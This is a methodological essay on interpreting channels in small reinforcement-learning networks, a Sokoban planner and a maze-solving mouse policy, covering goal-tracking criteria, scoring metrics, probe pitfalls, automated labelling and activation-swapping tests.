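Such shifts are common in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It is recurrent, so it carries some of its activations, called the hidden state, over from one pass to the next. It has three convolutional layers with 32 hidden-state channels each, or 96 altogether. The picture has one pixel per square and the grids never shrink, so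 every channel has one cell for each square of the 10×10 board, but most channels still do not line up with the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues measured the shifts by using linear regression to predict each channel's activations from 17 features of the game, such as whether a square contains an empty target or whether a box will later move up from it. They repeated this with the features shifted by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 squares along each axis, 25 combinations in all, and kept the shift with the smallest error. Then they checked the result for all 96 channels by eye.

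Only 25 channels needed no correction. One was off by two rows and one column, and the other 70 by a single row, a single column or one of each. All but one of the displaced channels had moved up, left or both. The first two convolutions may cause this pattern. Their windows are four cells wide and so have no central cell, which means each convolution can shift the picture by half a cell, and the two together by a whole cell.

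On a board where paths are one square wide, an error of one cell puts a path inside a wall. It can also change what a channel appears to mean. For example, one channel marks where the player will move down, and it copies part of its map from a channel that marks where a box will move down. The copy is shifted up one square because a player pushing a box down stands directly above it. Removing this shift by mistake would make the player's channel look like a second copy of the box's channel.

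### Writing down the criterion

Researchers should write down what counts as tracking the goal before they look at the maps, because nearly every map has a bright spot somewhere. For the maze network, a simple criterion would be that the channel's highest activation lies within one cell of the cheese.

How many mazes does this require? Suppose a channel has nothing to do with the cheese and its highest activation falls on a random cell. Away from the edges, nine of the 256 cells lie within one cell of the cheese, so the channel matches by chance with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%. Among 128 such channels, the expected number of false matches in one maze is

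128 × 9/256 = 4.5

That is almost half as many as the 11 channels that Mini and colleagues found. If a channel must match in two independent mazes, the expected number is 128 × (9/256)² ≈ 0.16, and for three mazes it is about 0.006.

Looser criteria require more mazes to rule out false matches. Accepting a distance of up to two cells raises the chance of a false match in each maze to 25/256. Accepting the lowest activation as well as the highest, and any constant shift of up to two cells in each direction, allows 2 × 25 = 50 kinds of match and can multiply the number of false matches by up to 50.

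| Mazes | Peak within one cell | Peak within two cells | Peak or trough within one cell, after a constant shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 12.5 | at most 49 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.2 | at most 7.9 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.12 | at most 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | at most 0.01 |

The numbers also grow with the number of channels searched, so three layers of 128 channels would produce three times as many false matches.

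Real channels don't peak at random, so false matches can be more common than these figures suggest. A channel that responds to dead ends will match every time the cheese is in one. If all three mazes have cheese near the top-right corner, a channel that always peaks there will match all three. Adding mazes helps only if they have cheese in places that don't fit such patterns.

A strict criterion can also miss channels that do follow the cheese. Suppose such a channel peaks in the right place in only 90% of mazes, perhaps because walls sometimes disturb it. It would match in all ten mazes only 35% of the time, but in at least eight of them 93% of the time. Among 128 random channels, the expected number that match in at least eight is about one in a hundred million, so there is no need to require a match in all ten.

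Choosing channels also requires deciding how to treat negative activations, since these can track the goal. In the Heist network, strongly negative regions follow the corridors that the agent still has to visit, and they fade as it collects each object. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 near the end. Someone looking only for positive peaks would have missed this channel, and a single activation map would not have shown the change.

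A workable rule for the maze network might therefore have two conditions. First, in at least eight of ten mazes with the cheese in widely separated positions, the channel's most extreme activation has the same sign and lies within one cell of the cheese, allowing for one constant shift per channel. Second, in the second set of mazes, this activation stays in place when everything except the cheese changes. Channels that meet only one condition go on a list of doubtful cases, with the reason.

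### Labelling every channel of the Sokoban network

Taufeeque and colleagues labelled the whole hidden state by hand, so their list also includes the channels they couldn't explain. They later wrote an automatic labeller to repeat the search on four more networks. Because the network is recurrent, an activation map depends on when it is recorded as well as on the layer. The network runs its three layers three times before each move, and some channels show their pattern clearly only on the last run.

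| Group | Channels | What the maps mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box-movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one particular direction |
| Agent-movement | 10 | Squares from which the player will move in one particular direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The player's next move, in four channels at the player's square and in four across the whole grid |
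| Entity | 8 | Mostly target squares, in some cases also the player or boxes |
| No label | 21 | Nothing that the team could identify |

This network has three box-movement channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. An observer can therefore read a box's future path from several channels. The path is redundant in at least this sense, like the cheese's location in the maze network.

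The paper also includes the team's informal notes on individual channels, which are less clear-cut than the table. One unlabelled channel has the note "some box-left-moves?". Another, with the note "longer-term down moves?", is one of the 20 box-movement channels despite the question mark. In a third, which is in the combined-path group, the activation of a single square rises steadily during the second half of an episode, and the team noted that it could be tracking either time or the expected reward.

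The entity group is also mixed. The regression that measured the shifts predicts each channel's activations from the 17 features, and for the entity channels the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranges from 39% to 99%. The best-predicted channel is positive at targets and negative at boxes. The worst-predicted one activates when the player stands below a box that is already on a target. Of the other entity channels, one is negative at targets, and another marks the player and, only faintly, the targets.

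One channel in the combined-path group responds more strongly to targets than to anything else, with a correlation of 95%. The number of entity channels, eight, therefore isn't quite the number of channels that mark the goal. Finding that number would require going back to the notes and deciding how strongly a channel must mark the target to count.

### Location or plan

A channel can change whenever the goal moves without encoding the goal's location. Moving the goal usually changes the route, so channels that encode the route, such as the box-movement channels, change too. A high activation in a box-movement channel means that a box on that square will move in the channel's direction, and the marked squares form a path that ends beside the target. One of these channels is strongest near the target, so in a single activation map it could be mistaken for a channel that marks the target.

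To separate the two, Taufeeque and colleagues reran their regression with only the five features that describe the current picture: the player, the floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. They left out the 12 features that describe future moves, which should make little difference if a channel marks objects.

| Group | Correlation with all features | Current picture only |
|---|---|---|
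| Box-movement | 66% | 21% |
| Agent-movement, including next action | 51% | 13% |
| Combined path | 48% | 23% |
| Entity | 77% | 71% |
| No label | 40% | 16% |

The entity channels lose very little, while the movement channels lose more than half. The paper's text says the figures for the current picture are below 20% for every channel, which doesn't match its table. A low score in the second column means that a weighted sum of what is visible can't reproduce the map. The picture can still contain the information, since the network computes its plan from the picture.

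Changing one wall of a maze can help distinguish a channel that encodes the goal's location from one that encodes the route to it. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* uses two mazes that differ in a single wall, so that the route to the cheese starts upward in one and to the right in the other. The cheese stays in the same place, so a channel that encodes only its location should not react, but channel 121 in the last convolutional layer reacts strongly. The paper rotates the pair to get eight mazes and sums the channel's activations in each. The sum is 36.7 and 35.3 in the two mazes where the route starts upward, and between 1.4 and 10.4 in the other six. The only spatial pattern is that high values appear around the mouse.

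Channel 121 looks like a signal to go up, and channel 73 of the same layer looks like a signal to go right. These signals almost always point towards the cheese when it is in the top-right region, as in training, but often don't when it is elsewhere. One test used mazes with the cheese outside that region, the mouse on the decision square and a high total activation in channel 73. The path to the cheese led right in only 33% of these mazes, but the mouse's most likely move was to the right in 98%. Someone who used only mazes like those in training would have concluded that channel 73 gives the direction of the cheese.

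The 11 channels in the middle of the network look much more like location channels. They activate at the cheese, not along a corridor or around the mouse. The network's structure also limits what they can encode, because each cell at this layer depends only on the part of the picture within about five cells of it, or eight maze squares. In a large maze, the activations around the cheese therefore cannot encode the whole route from a distant mouse. They could still encode something about the walls near the cheese, which maps in which only the cheese moves would not reveal.

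## How visual inspection goes wrong and which measurements catch it

Mini and colleagues picked their 11 channels by looking at activation maps. This method can include a channel that doesn't track the cheese or miss one that does. Both errors are hard to notice afterwards, because papers usually show the maps that looked right. A few simple measurements catch most of these errors, though each one misses some.

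### Channels that follow something else

A channel may respond to something that usually accompanies the cheese. For example, a channel might have the value 1 in the 3×3 block of cells in the top-right corner and 0 everywhere else, wherever the cheese is. In a full-size training maze, the cheese is always inside that block, so the channel seems to track it until the cheese is moved elsewhere. Mini and colleagues avoided this mistake, since the patches in their printed maps move with the cheese.

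It's harder to spot a channel that follows the cheese in some mazes and something else in others. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran into this problem with the language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four collections of text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Each collection on its own suggested a clear meaning for neuron 221, but the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

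Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small region of BERT's activation space. Sentences close together in that space tend to be about similar things, so the sentences furthest along a neuron's direction will probably have something in common, whether or not the neuron encodes it. Annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 82% of the sentence sets for random mixtures of neurons, compared with 80% for single neurons.

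In the maze network, the choice of mazes has the same effect as the choice of text. Channel 73 in the last convolutional layer seems to give the direction of the cheese as long as the mazes resemble those in training. To avoid being misled, researchers can draw maps for several kinds of maze and keep a channel only if one description fits all of them. The paper's main example shows channel 55 in a single maze with the cheese in three places, so readers can't tell how much the walls affect the channel. It would also help to draw maps for random mixtures of the 128 channels and count how many mixtures seem to track the cheese.

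It also helps to compare the trained network with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that several popular methods give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The cheese is the only yellow object in the picture, so even a random filter will usually give a different value there than on the brown squares around it. An untrained network could therefore easily have channels that track the cheese, but they wouldn't be evidence that training had taught the network to represent its goal. Mini and colleagues don't report how many channels track the cheese in an untrained network.

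### Tracking channels that are hard to see

Tracking channels can also be weak, negative or offset from the picture. Taufeeque and colleagues' notes on the Sokoban network include examples of all three. They describe one channel's pattern of sideways moves as "very very faint" and left the channel unlabelled. Another channel, which encodes downward box moves, is negative where a box will move down. A third is negative where the player will move down without pushing a box and positive where the player will move up, and its whole map is shifted one square down and one to the left.

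A weak channel can look blank on a shared colour scale, but its correlation with the cheese's location reveals it, because multiplying every activation by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation. For the same reason, the correlation doesn't show whether the channel is strong enough to matter, so the range of its activations should appear next to the score. A negative channel has a dark spot at the goal and a strongly negative correlation. In a displaced channel, the spot stays at a constant offset from the goal, and scoring the map at several shifts will find it. If the information is in the overall strength of the map, as in the Heist network, none of these scores helps, and one should compare the channel's average activation for different goals instead.

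Mini and colleagues probably missed some of the network's information about the cheese. Putting cheese on a square attracts the mouse there more reliably than editing all 11 channels to mark that square, so they conclude that the network has other mechanisms for seeking cheese. This conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because each edit set one cell per channel to a fixed value, which only roughly imitates what real cheese does to those channels.

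Some of the information that seems to be missing from individual maps may be spread over many channels. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at the 64 maps from the maze network's first convolutional layer. They saw walls, paths and corners, but no map that activated specifically at the cheese or the mouse. In a convolutional layer of the second Impala block, several maps had a peak just below the mouse, but none had a peak at the cheese.

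They then treated each cell of the first layer's grid as a point with 64 coordinates, one for its value in each channel, and grouped cells with similar values. Every group now corresponded to the mouse, the cheese, a straight path or a corner. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose channel A is 1 on walls and channel B is 1 on corridors, and both are 1 at the cheese:

| Square | Channel A | Channel B | A + B − 1 |
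|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Channel A looks like a map of the walls and channel B like a map of the corridors. Neither looks like a cheese channel, but a filter in the next layer can pick out the cheese by adding the two channels.

The grouping was only partly automatic. One algorithm put each of the mouse's cells in its own group, and another scattered them among unrelated groups. Trim and Grayston could identify the mouse's cells only by checking where they lay in the previous layer. The same was true of the cheese's cells, though they were less spread out. The analysis used a single maze, so it doesn't show whether the cheese has the same combination of values in other mazes.

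The method mostly failed at channel 55's layer, where one algorithm put a large part of the grid into one group and each remaining cell in its own group. The result from the first layer therefore shows that inspecting channels one at a time can miss the cheese, but it can't be used to correct the count of 11.

### Chosen examples and unblinded viewers

People find patterns in random material too. As a control, Bolukbasi and colleagues included sets of ten randomly chosen sentences without telling the annotators which sets these were. Both annotators found a pattern in 14% of the random sets, and only one did in another 38%. Some annotators also saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another reported 40 in 25.

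The count of 11 has this problem because Mini and colleagues state no threshold for tracking the cheese, and they don't report how many people judged each channel or whether anyone judged the maps without knowing where the cheese was. A second viewer would almost certainly include channel 55, which clearly tracks the cheese, but could easily have judged the less obvious channels differently and counted eight or 15 in total. The team's later experiments tested the 11 channels as a group, so they don't show which of the borderline channels track the cheese.

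A blinded test would be easy to run. The viewer sees a map with one cell marked and judges whether the mark belongs to that map. The marked cell is the cheese's true cell half the time, and otherwise a distant cell taken from another maze. With ten trials per channel, a viewer who guesses gets all ten right with probability 1/1,024, so the expected number of channels passing by luck is 0.125 out of 128. If nine correct answers are enough to pass, the expected number rises to 1.4.

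Choosing which maps to print causes a related problem, since a page can be filled with convincing examples from a channel that follows the cheese in only half of all mazes. Printing maps for a random sample of mazes solves this with no extra work. The printed maps should include channels that the viewer rejected, because readers can't otherwise judge how strict the viewer was.

Feature visualisations are even less reliable. These are artificial images, each built step by step to activate one unit as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added a small circuit to an image classifier so that one unit responded to feathers in photographs while its visualisation showed a doughnut. They rearranged the visualisations of the entire last layer this way, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

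Geirhos and colleagues also found problems in ordinary networks. Through the first two-thirds of a standard classifier, the activations produced by a class's visualisation were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than to those from photographs of other classes. They therefore recommend using visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

Activation maps don't have this weakness, because the input is a real maze, but part of the argument still applies to them. Geirhos and colleagues prove that you can learn almost nothing about a function's other values from the location of its maximum, unless you already know a lot about the function. Checking only that a channel's brightest cell is at the cheese therefore reveals very little about the other 255 cells, which also feed into later layers.

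### Scoring a map against the cheese's location

The most useful single measurement is the correlation between a channel's map and a second grid that has 1 in the cheese's cell and 0 elsewhere. If a_i is the channel's activation in cell i, c_i is the value in the second grid, and ā and c̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / √(Σ (a_i − ā)² · Σ (c_i − c̄)²)

For one maze with N cells, this simplifies to

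r = (a_cheese − ā) / (σ · √(N − 1))

where σ is the standard deviation of the map. Take this 4×4 map, with the cheese in the cell that has the value 4:

```
0  0  0  0
0  4  2  0
0  0  0  0
0  0  0  0
```

The average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 1.053, so r = 3.625 / (1.053 × 3.873) = 0.89. Without the 2 next to the cheese, r would be exactly 1.

Two other scores are common. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the cheese's cell has a higher value than a randomly chosen other cell, with ties counting half. Intersection over union, or IoU, first applies a threshold to the map. It then divides the number of cells that are both above the threshold and at the cheese by the number that are either. With a threshold that accepts values of 2 or more, the scores are:

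| Map | Correlation | AUC | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The map above | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Same map with all signs reversed | −0.89 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Same map, but the cheese is one cell to the left of the 4 | −0.09 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 4 at the cheese, 3 in the rest of its row, 0 elsewhere | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The displaced map fails on all three scores, so one has to try several shifts. The last map gets a perfect AUC although it mostly marks a row. AUC scores are too high when the target is a single cell in a large grid. On the maze network's 16×16 grid, the AUC is still above 0.95 when 12 cells are brighter than the cheese.

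Scores should come from the pooled cells of many mazes. The choice of mazes matters as much for scores as for inspection. On full-size training mazes, the imaginary channel that always lights up the top-right corner has an AUC of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.33. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, its AUC is 0.5 and its correlation is zero.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 such scores on units in vision and language models. In one test, they randomly deleted half of a unit's correct labels. In another, they added random wrong labels until the number of labels doubled. A useful score should fall in both tests. For units whose function is known, they also measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

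| Score | Units where it fell after deleting labels | Units where it fell after adding labels | Ranking of known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |

AUC performed poorly mainly on rare concepts. When a concept applied to more than 10% of the inputs, every score except recall detected the extra labels. The cheese takes up one cell in 256, or 0.4%, so correlation is the better choice for the maze network.

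Recall here means the share of strongly activating inputs that fit the description. A person who finds the bright spot on a map and checks whether the cheese is there is measuring something close to this. High recall doesn't rule out a description that is too broad. For a channel that marks the cheese, "corridor square" would have perfect recall, because the cheese is always in a corridor.

Oikarinen and colleagues also show that selecting examples by activation strength can make a good score worse at detecting wrong labels. When they took half of their sample from the strongest activations, adding wrong labels lowered the correlation for only 60.3% of units, down from 99.9%. Scoring a channel mainly on mazes where its map looks striking will cause the same problem.

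The best-known scoring method for convolutional channels comes from *Network Dissection* (2017). It sets each channel's threshold so that only 0.5% of the channel's activations across the whole dataset exceed it. It then enlarges the channel's activation map to the size of the image and calculates the intersection over union (IoU) between the area above the threshold and the area people have labelled with a concept such as "dog". According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), a channel counts as a detector if its IoU is above 0.04.

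This threshold is low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units meet it, even in the network that *Network Dissection* rated most interpretable. The 2023 paper also objects that overlap doesn't show whether a unit plays any part in how the network handles the concept.

The 0.04 cut-off would be much too lenient for the maze network. If the method were applied directly to the 16×16 grid, the threshold would let through 0.5% of the 256 cells, an average of 1.28 per maze. A channel that marked the cheese in a share h of the mazes would then have an IoU of h/(2.28 − h), which exceeds the cut-off once h reaches 9%. A channel that marked the cheese every time would still score only 0.78, because the threshold lets through more than one cell per maze. Negative channels would score close to zero however well they tracked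 the cheese.

### Regression and automatic labels in the Sokoban network

Correlation with one location shows whether a channel tracks the goal, but not what else it responds to. Taufeeque and colleagues covered more possibilities by regressing the channels on 17 features of the game. The regression's predictions had a higher average correlation with the box-movement channels (66.4%) and the target channels (76.7%) than with the unlabeled channels (40.2%), as expected if the labels are right.

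The check is weaker than it appears from these three numbers. For the channels that combine several directions, the correlation is less than eight points higher than for unlabelled channels. The regression also uses all 17 features at once, so a high correlation means that some mixture of them fits the channel, and that mixture may not be the one the label describes. The team also kept the best of 25 shifts for each channel, which somewhat inflates even a meaningless channel's score. Repeating the procedure with features taken from the wrong boards would show how high a meaningless channel can score.

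Taufeeque and colleagues point to an error in the other direction. They call their correlations lower bounds because the features are mostly yes-or-no facts about each square, while the activations build up gradually and can also represent plans that the network later drops.

When features are correlated, their regression coefficients don't reliably show how important each one is. In Mini and colleagues' predictions of the mouse's choices, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese has a coefficient of −0.516 with three distances in the regression and +0.523 with six, although the paper describes the sign as stable. The positive coefficient would mean that a longer distance helped the mouse get the cheese. The three extra distances raise the accuracy by only 1.7 points. Regressing a channel on the cheese's position, the corner's position and the distance between them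 would have the same problem.

Taufeeque and colleagues used AUC to label channels automatically in four more independently trained Sokoban networks. For each channel, their program measures how well the activations predict whether a box or the player will later move in a given direction from each square. It tries different shifts and both signs, and assigns a label if the AUC is above 0.95. A channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if the reverse is true.

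The team tested the program on the network they had already labelled by hand. It found three of the four channels that mark the next move at the player's square and all four that spread the next move across the grid. For the box and agent channels, its F1-score was 73.7%. The F1-score combines the share of the program's labels that are right with the share of the true labels that it finds. For example, two lists of 38 channels that have 28 in common get an F1-score of 73.7%. The counts for the five networks are:

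| Network | Box-movement channels | Agent-movement channels |
|---|---|---|
| Original, labelled by hand | 20 | 10 |
| Original, labelled automatically | 31 | 7 |
| Second | 21 | 7 |
| Third | 28 | 8 |
| Fourth | 27 | 8 |
| Fifth | 27 | 6 |

All five networks have many channels for the same kind of move, so this redundancy is not an accident of one training run. The exact number of channels is much less certain. Changing the counting method raises the original network's total from 20 box channels to 31, a bigger difference than between any two of the other networks. This is probably because some channels that combine several directions predict one of them well enough to pass the threshold. Nobody has checked the program's labels in the other four networks by hand.

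The count of 11 channels for the maze network needs the same caution because it comes from one network and one informal criterion. An explicit threshold could raise or lower it substantially.

### Why a probe's weights are a poor guide

Training a probe on all 128 channels at once may not be a reliable way to avoid these choices. The probe learns a weight for each channel, but it might give large weights to channels that don't track the cheese. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes in the Sokoban network had given weight to the path channels but also to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing activations with those probes steered the network less reliably than editing the path channels themselves.

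A probe does this because its training rewards accurate prediction, and a correlated channel improves the prediction whenever the real one is noisy. Suppose s is the cheese's horizontal position, scaled to have variance 1. Channel A holds s plus an error with variance 0.5. Channel B holds the position of some feature of the walls, which also has variance 1, is unrelated to A's error and has a correlation of 0.8 with s. The most accurate linear prediction of s is

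0.42 · A + 0.47 · B

Channel B gets the larger weight, although B would not change if the cheese moved. When the cheese and the wall feature are correlated, the average squared error is 0.21. In mazes where they are unrelated, the error rises to 0.64. A probe trained on A alone would have an error of 0.33 in both cases.

A probe can give a large weight to a channel that is uncorrelated with the cheese's position. If channel A = s + w, where s encodes the cheese's position and w is the effect of a nearby wall, and channel B = w, then A − B gives the cheese's position perfectly. The probe needs B only to cancel the wall's effect on A.

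Redundancy makes the weights even harder to interpret. If 11 channels are identical, any set of weights with the same sum gives the same prediction. Probes usually include a penalty on squared weights, which is smallest when the weights are equal, so each channel gets about one eleventh of the total. A channel that encodes the variable perfectly can therefore get a smaller weight than a mediocre channel with no duplicates.

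A probe's accuracy is more useful than its weights. Training a probe on one channel at a time shows whether each channel is enough to locate the cheese. A probe trained on the 117 channels that Mini and colleagues left out would show how much visual inspection missed, including information spread over several channels. The cheese's location should vary across the whole maze in the probe's training data, to break the correlation with the corner.

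A linear probe could read the wall-and-corridor code above by adding the two channels. If the cheese's position depended on whether two channels had the same sign, reading it would require a nonlinear probe. But a nonlinear probe can also compute things that the network never computes, so its success is weaker evidence of what later layers can use.

### Software that labels channels

Much recent work replaces the human viewer with software, usually a language model that proposes what activates a unit. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) criticises earlier systems for assuming that every neuron has a well-defined function, when some are redundant or lead to misleading concepts. It adds a step that tests whether the proposed concept strongly activates the neuron. Its concepts passed this test about 1.5 times as often as the best earlier method's.

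This test catches descriptions that are wrong or too broad, but not ones that are too narrow. The description "cheese in the top-right corner" would pass even if the channel responds to cheese anywhere. Oikarinen and colleagues found that evaluations using images generated from the description have the same bias, because those images never include the other things that activate the unit. *LINE* (2026), a system that repeatedly refines its descriptions of vision neurons, may also describe only one of several things a neuron responds to, and improve its score without finding the others.

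Comparing software's results with people's doesn't fully solve the problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines AI systems that design their own experiments on a network and warns that apparent agreement with human explanations can hide deeper problems with the evaluation. A program that also found 11 cheese channels would add little support to the count if its developers had tuned it to match the human list.

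Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that a simple rule can do well on tests of feature descriptions without using the descriptions. In one common test, a language model reads a description of a feature in GPT-2 small and a snippet of text with some words or word fragments marked, then decides whether the marked parts fit the description. Snippets that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, and those that did had 1.9. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number of marks in the non-activating snippets, reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over the two kinds of snippet. The language models that read the descriptions reached 0.838. A similar rule that wasn't given that number reached 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

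A predictor could also score well using position alone. The test's designers had cut most of the snippets to put the strongest activation exactly in the middle, where it fell in 91.3% of the activating snippets. Predicting a high activation there and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.732 with the true activations, without any description. Chen concludes that a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a description is good, but doesn't conclude that published comparisons between systems are wrong.

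Chen's remedy is to report each score next to the best score that a rule can get without reading the description. The equivalent for the maze network is to take maps that can't depend on the cheese and score them on the same mazes as the real channels. One such map, the fixed patch in the top-right corner, reaches an AUC of 0.98 on training mazes, so an AUC of 0.98 on those mazes is no evidence that a real channel tracks the cheese.

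## Testing the chosen channels by swapping in activations from other mazes

An activation map can show that channel 55 marks the cheese, but not that later layers use the mark. Resampling, which replaces channels' activations with those from another maze, tests whether they do. If the 11 channels influence the mouse only through the cheese's location, the mouse should behave as before when the replacement activations come from a maze with different walls but the cheese in the same place. Its behaviour should change when they come from a maze with the cheese somewhere else. Mini and colleagues ran both kinds of swap.

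### Which swaps should make no difference

The experiment is a simple case of causal scrubbing, a general method for checking explanations of how a network works. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from the observation that every explanation implies that some activations can be swapped between inputs without harming performance. Suppose someone thinks that a unit checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass this check, so the unit's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation permits, choosing the replacements at random, and measures how much worse the network performs.

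In the maze network, the explanation is that the 11 channels depend only on the cheese's position in the image, while the other 117 may depend on anything. An experimenter may therefore replace activations only in the 11 channels, and only with activations from a maze that has its cheese at the same position.

Setting the channels to zero (a form of ablation) would test whether the network still works without them. Swapping tests whether their activations contain relevant information, which Redwood Research argue is the relevant question. Channel 55's activations are usually about −0.2 at positions away from the cheese, so a grid of zeros is an unusual input to the later layers and might change their output for that reason alone. A swap uses values that the channel takes in some maze.

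The procedure has six steps:

1. Calculate the network's action probabilities in a target maze, with the mouse on each free square in turn.
2. Generate a second maze at random, with the cheese at the same position in the image. Run the network on it and save the activations of the 11 channels.
3. Run the network on the target maze again. At the chosen layer, replace the 11 channels with the saved ones and let the later layers finish as usual.
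4. Compare the new action probabilities with the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a second maze that has its cheese anywhere.
6. Repeat everything with 11 channels chosen at random from the other 117.

Both kinds of swap bring in new walls, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the cheese's position. Step 6 uses random channels for comparison because any swap disturbs the network a little. The comparison also tests whether the 11 channels differ from the rest of the layer. The cheese was the only source of reward in training, so most of the layer might depend on where it is.

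Mini and colleagues describe step 2 in two ways. In the blog post, the activations for all 11 channels come from one second maze, but the paper's list of steps generates a new maze for each channel. If the cheese positions differ across those new mazes, the channels could mark 11 different positions and give the mouse no single place to go, whereas activations from one maze all mark the same false position.

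### The mouse's choice at the decision square

Mini and colleagues first looked at the mouse's routes in individual mazes. Swapping in activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place left the routes unchanged. The mouse went to the top-right corner when the activations came from a maze with cheese near that corner, and usually also when they came from a maze with cheese in the bottom right. The team interprets this as the mouse acting as if the cheese had moved, since it often ignores real cheese that is far from the top right.

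But a mouse that had lost track of the cheese would also go to the top right in both cases. To rule this out, the false position has to be somewhere the mouse would not otherwise go, such as the end of a side branch off the route to the corner.

The team then measured how often a swap changes the most likely action at the decision square. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese positions differed and in 11% when they were the same. If each maze contributed one swap of each kind, these are 80 and 22 mazes, with standard errors of about 3.5 and 2.2 percentage points, so the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

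If the 11 channels depended only on the cheese's position, the 11% would be zero. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also weakly affect behaviour through something other than the cheese's position. This experiment had no random channels for comparison, so it doesn't show whether 11% is high or low for a swap of 11 channels.

The 40% is harder to judge. It shouldn't be 100%, because the mouse ignores the cheese in some mazes and the false position may lie in the same direction as the true one. A good benchmark would be how often the action changes when the cheese itself moves in the picture, with all 128 channels free to respond, but Mini and colleagues don't report this. The 11 channels would account for most of the cheese's influence on this choice if that figure were 45%, but about half if it were 80%.

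The reported results also don't include which way the mouse turned. An action counts as changed whether the mouse heads for the false position or just stops heading for the true one. Counting only moves towards the false position would make the test much stricter.

### Average changes across the whole maze

The second experiment included the random channels but used a less specific measure. For each of 30 mazes, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over all free squares. For one square, the change is the total variation distance

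TV = ½ Σ_a |p(a) − q(a)|

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after the swap. It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the mouse switches from one certain action to another. (The paper also calls the measure an average absolute difference, which for five actions would be 0.4 times as large. This wouldn't affect comparisons between the results.)

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese anywhere |
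|---|---|---|
| The 11 tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

For the random channels, the cheese's position makes almost no difference. For the tracking channels, changing the position increases the effect by 0.38 percentage points, or 43%. This is the pattern the hypothesis predicts, but it is faint. The top-left figure should be close to zero, but it is 70% of the figure next to it. It is also higher than the figure for the random channels, although nobody claimed that those channels were independent of the walls. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, thought the results were a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true.

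The example in Mini and colleagues' blog post looks much better than the average. The change was 0.2% with the cheese in the same place and 1.3% with it elsewhere. The team note, however, that another same-place swap in that maze gave a larger change.

The 0.88% could have several causes. Both the walls near the cheese and the mouse can affect the channels' values there. The blog post's procedure runs the network on the second maze once and reuses the saved activations for every position of the mouse in the target maze. If the mouse normally alters the 11 channels when it is near the cheese, the swap removes that effect.

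### The team's two replies

Mini and colleagues' first reply is that they probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour. As evidence, they compare channel 55 with channel 52, which they picked at random:

| Channel replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| 52 | 0.06% | 0.06% |

Channel 52 has less effect under either kind of swap. This is only one channel, but the explanation is plausible because channels that stand out by eye tend to have large activations. It would explain why the 11 tracking channels have more effect than random ones even when the cheese stays in the same place.

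The first reply does not explain why the 0.88% is so far from zero. If a channel depends only on the cheese's position, a swap that preserves the position leaves its activations unchanged, however influential the channel is. The reply therefore supports the comparison with random channels, but not the hypothesis that the 11 channels depend only on position.

A fairer control would use many random sets of channels, each with the same overall influence as the 11 chosen channels. Using many sets would show how often the gap between the two kinds of swap reaches 0.38 points by chance. The published averages have no margins of error.

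The second reply is that the average does not reflect where the changes happen. Many tiny changes can produce the same average as a few decisive ones. A full-size maze without loops has 337 free squares: 169 that are always corridor and 168 that connect them. If a swap completely reverses the mouse's choice at the decision square and changes nothing else, the average change is 1/337, or 0.3%. That is half the average change from swapping random channels, even though the mouse may end up in a different part of the maze.

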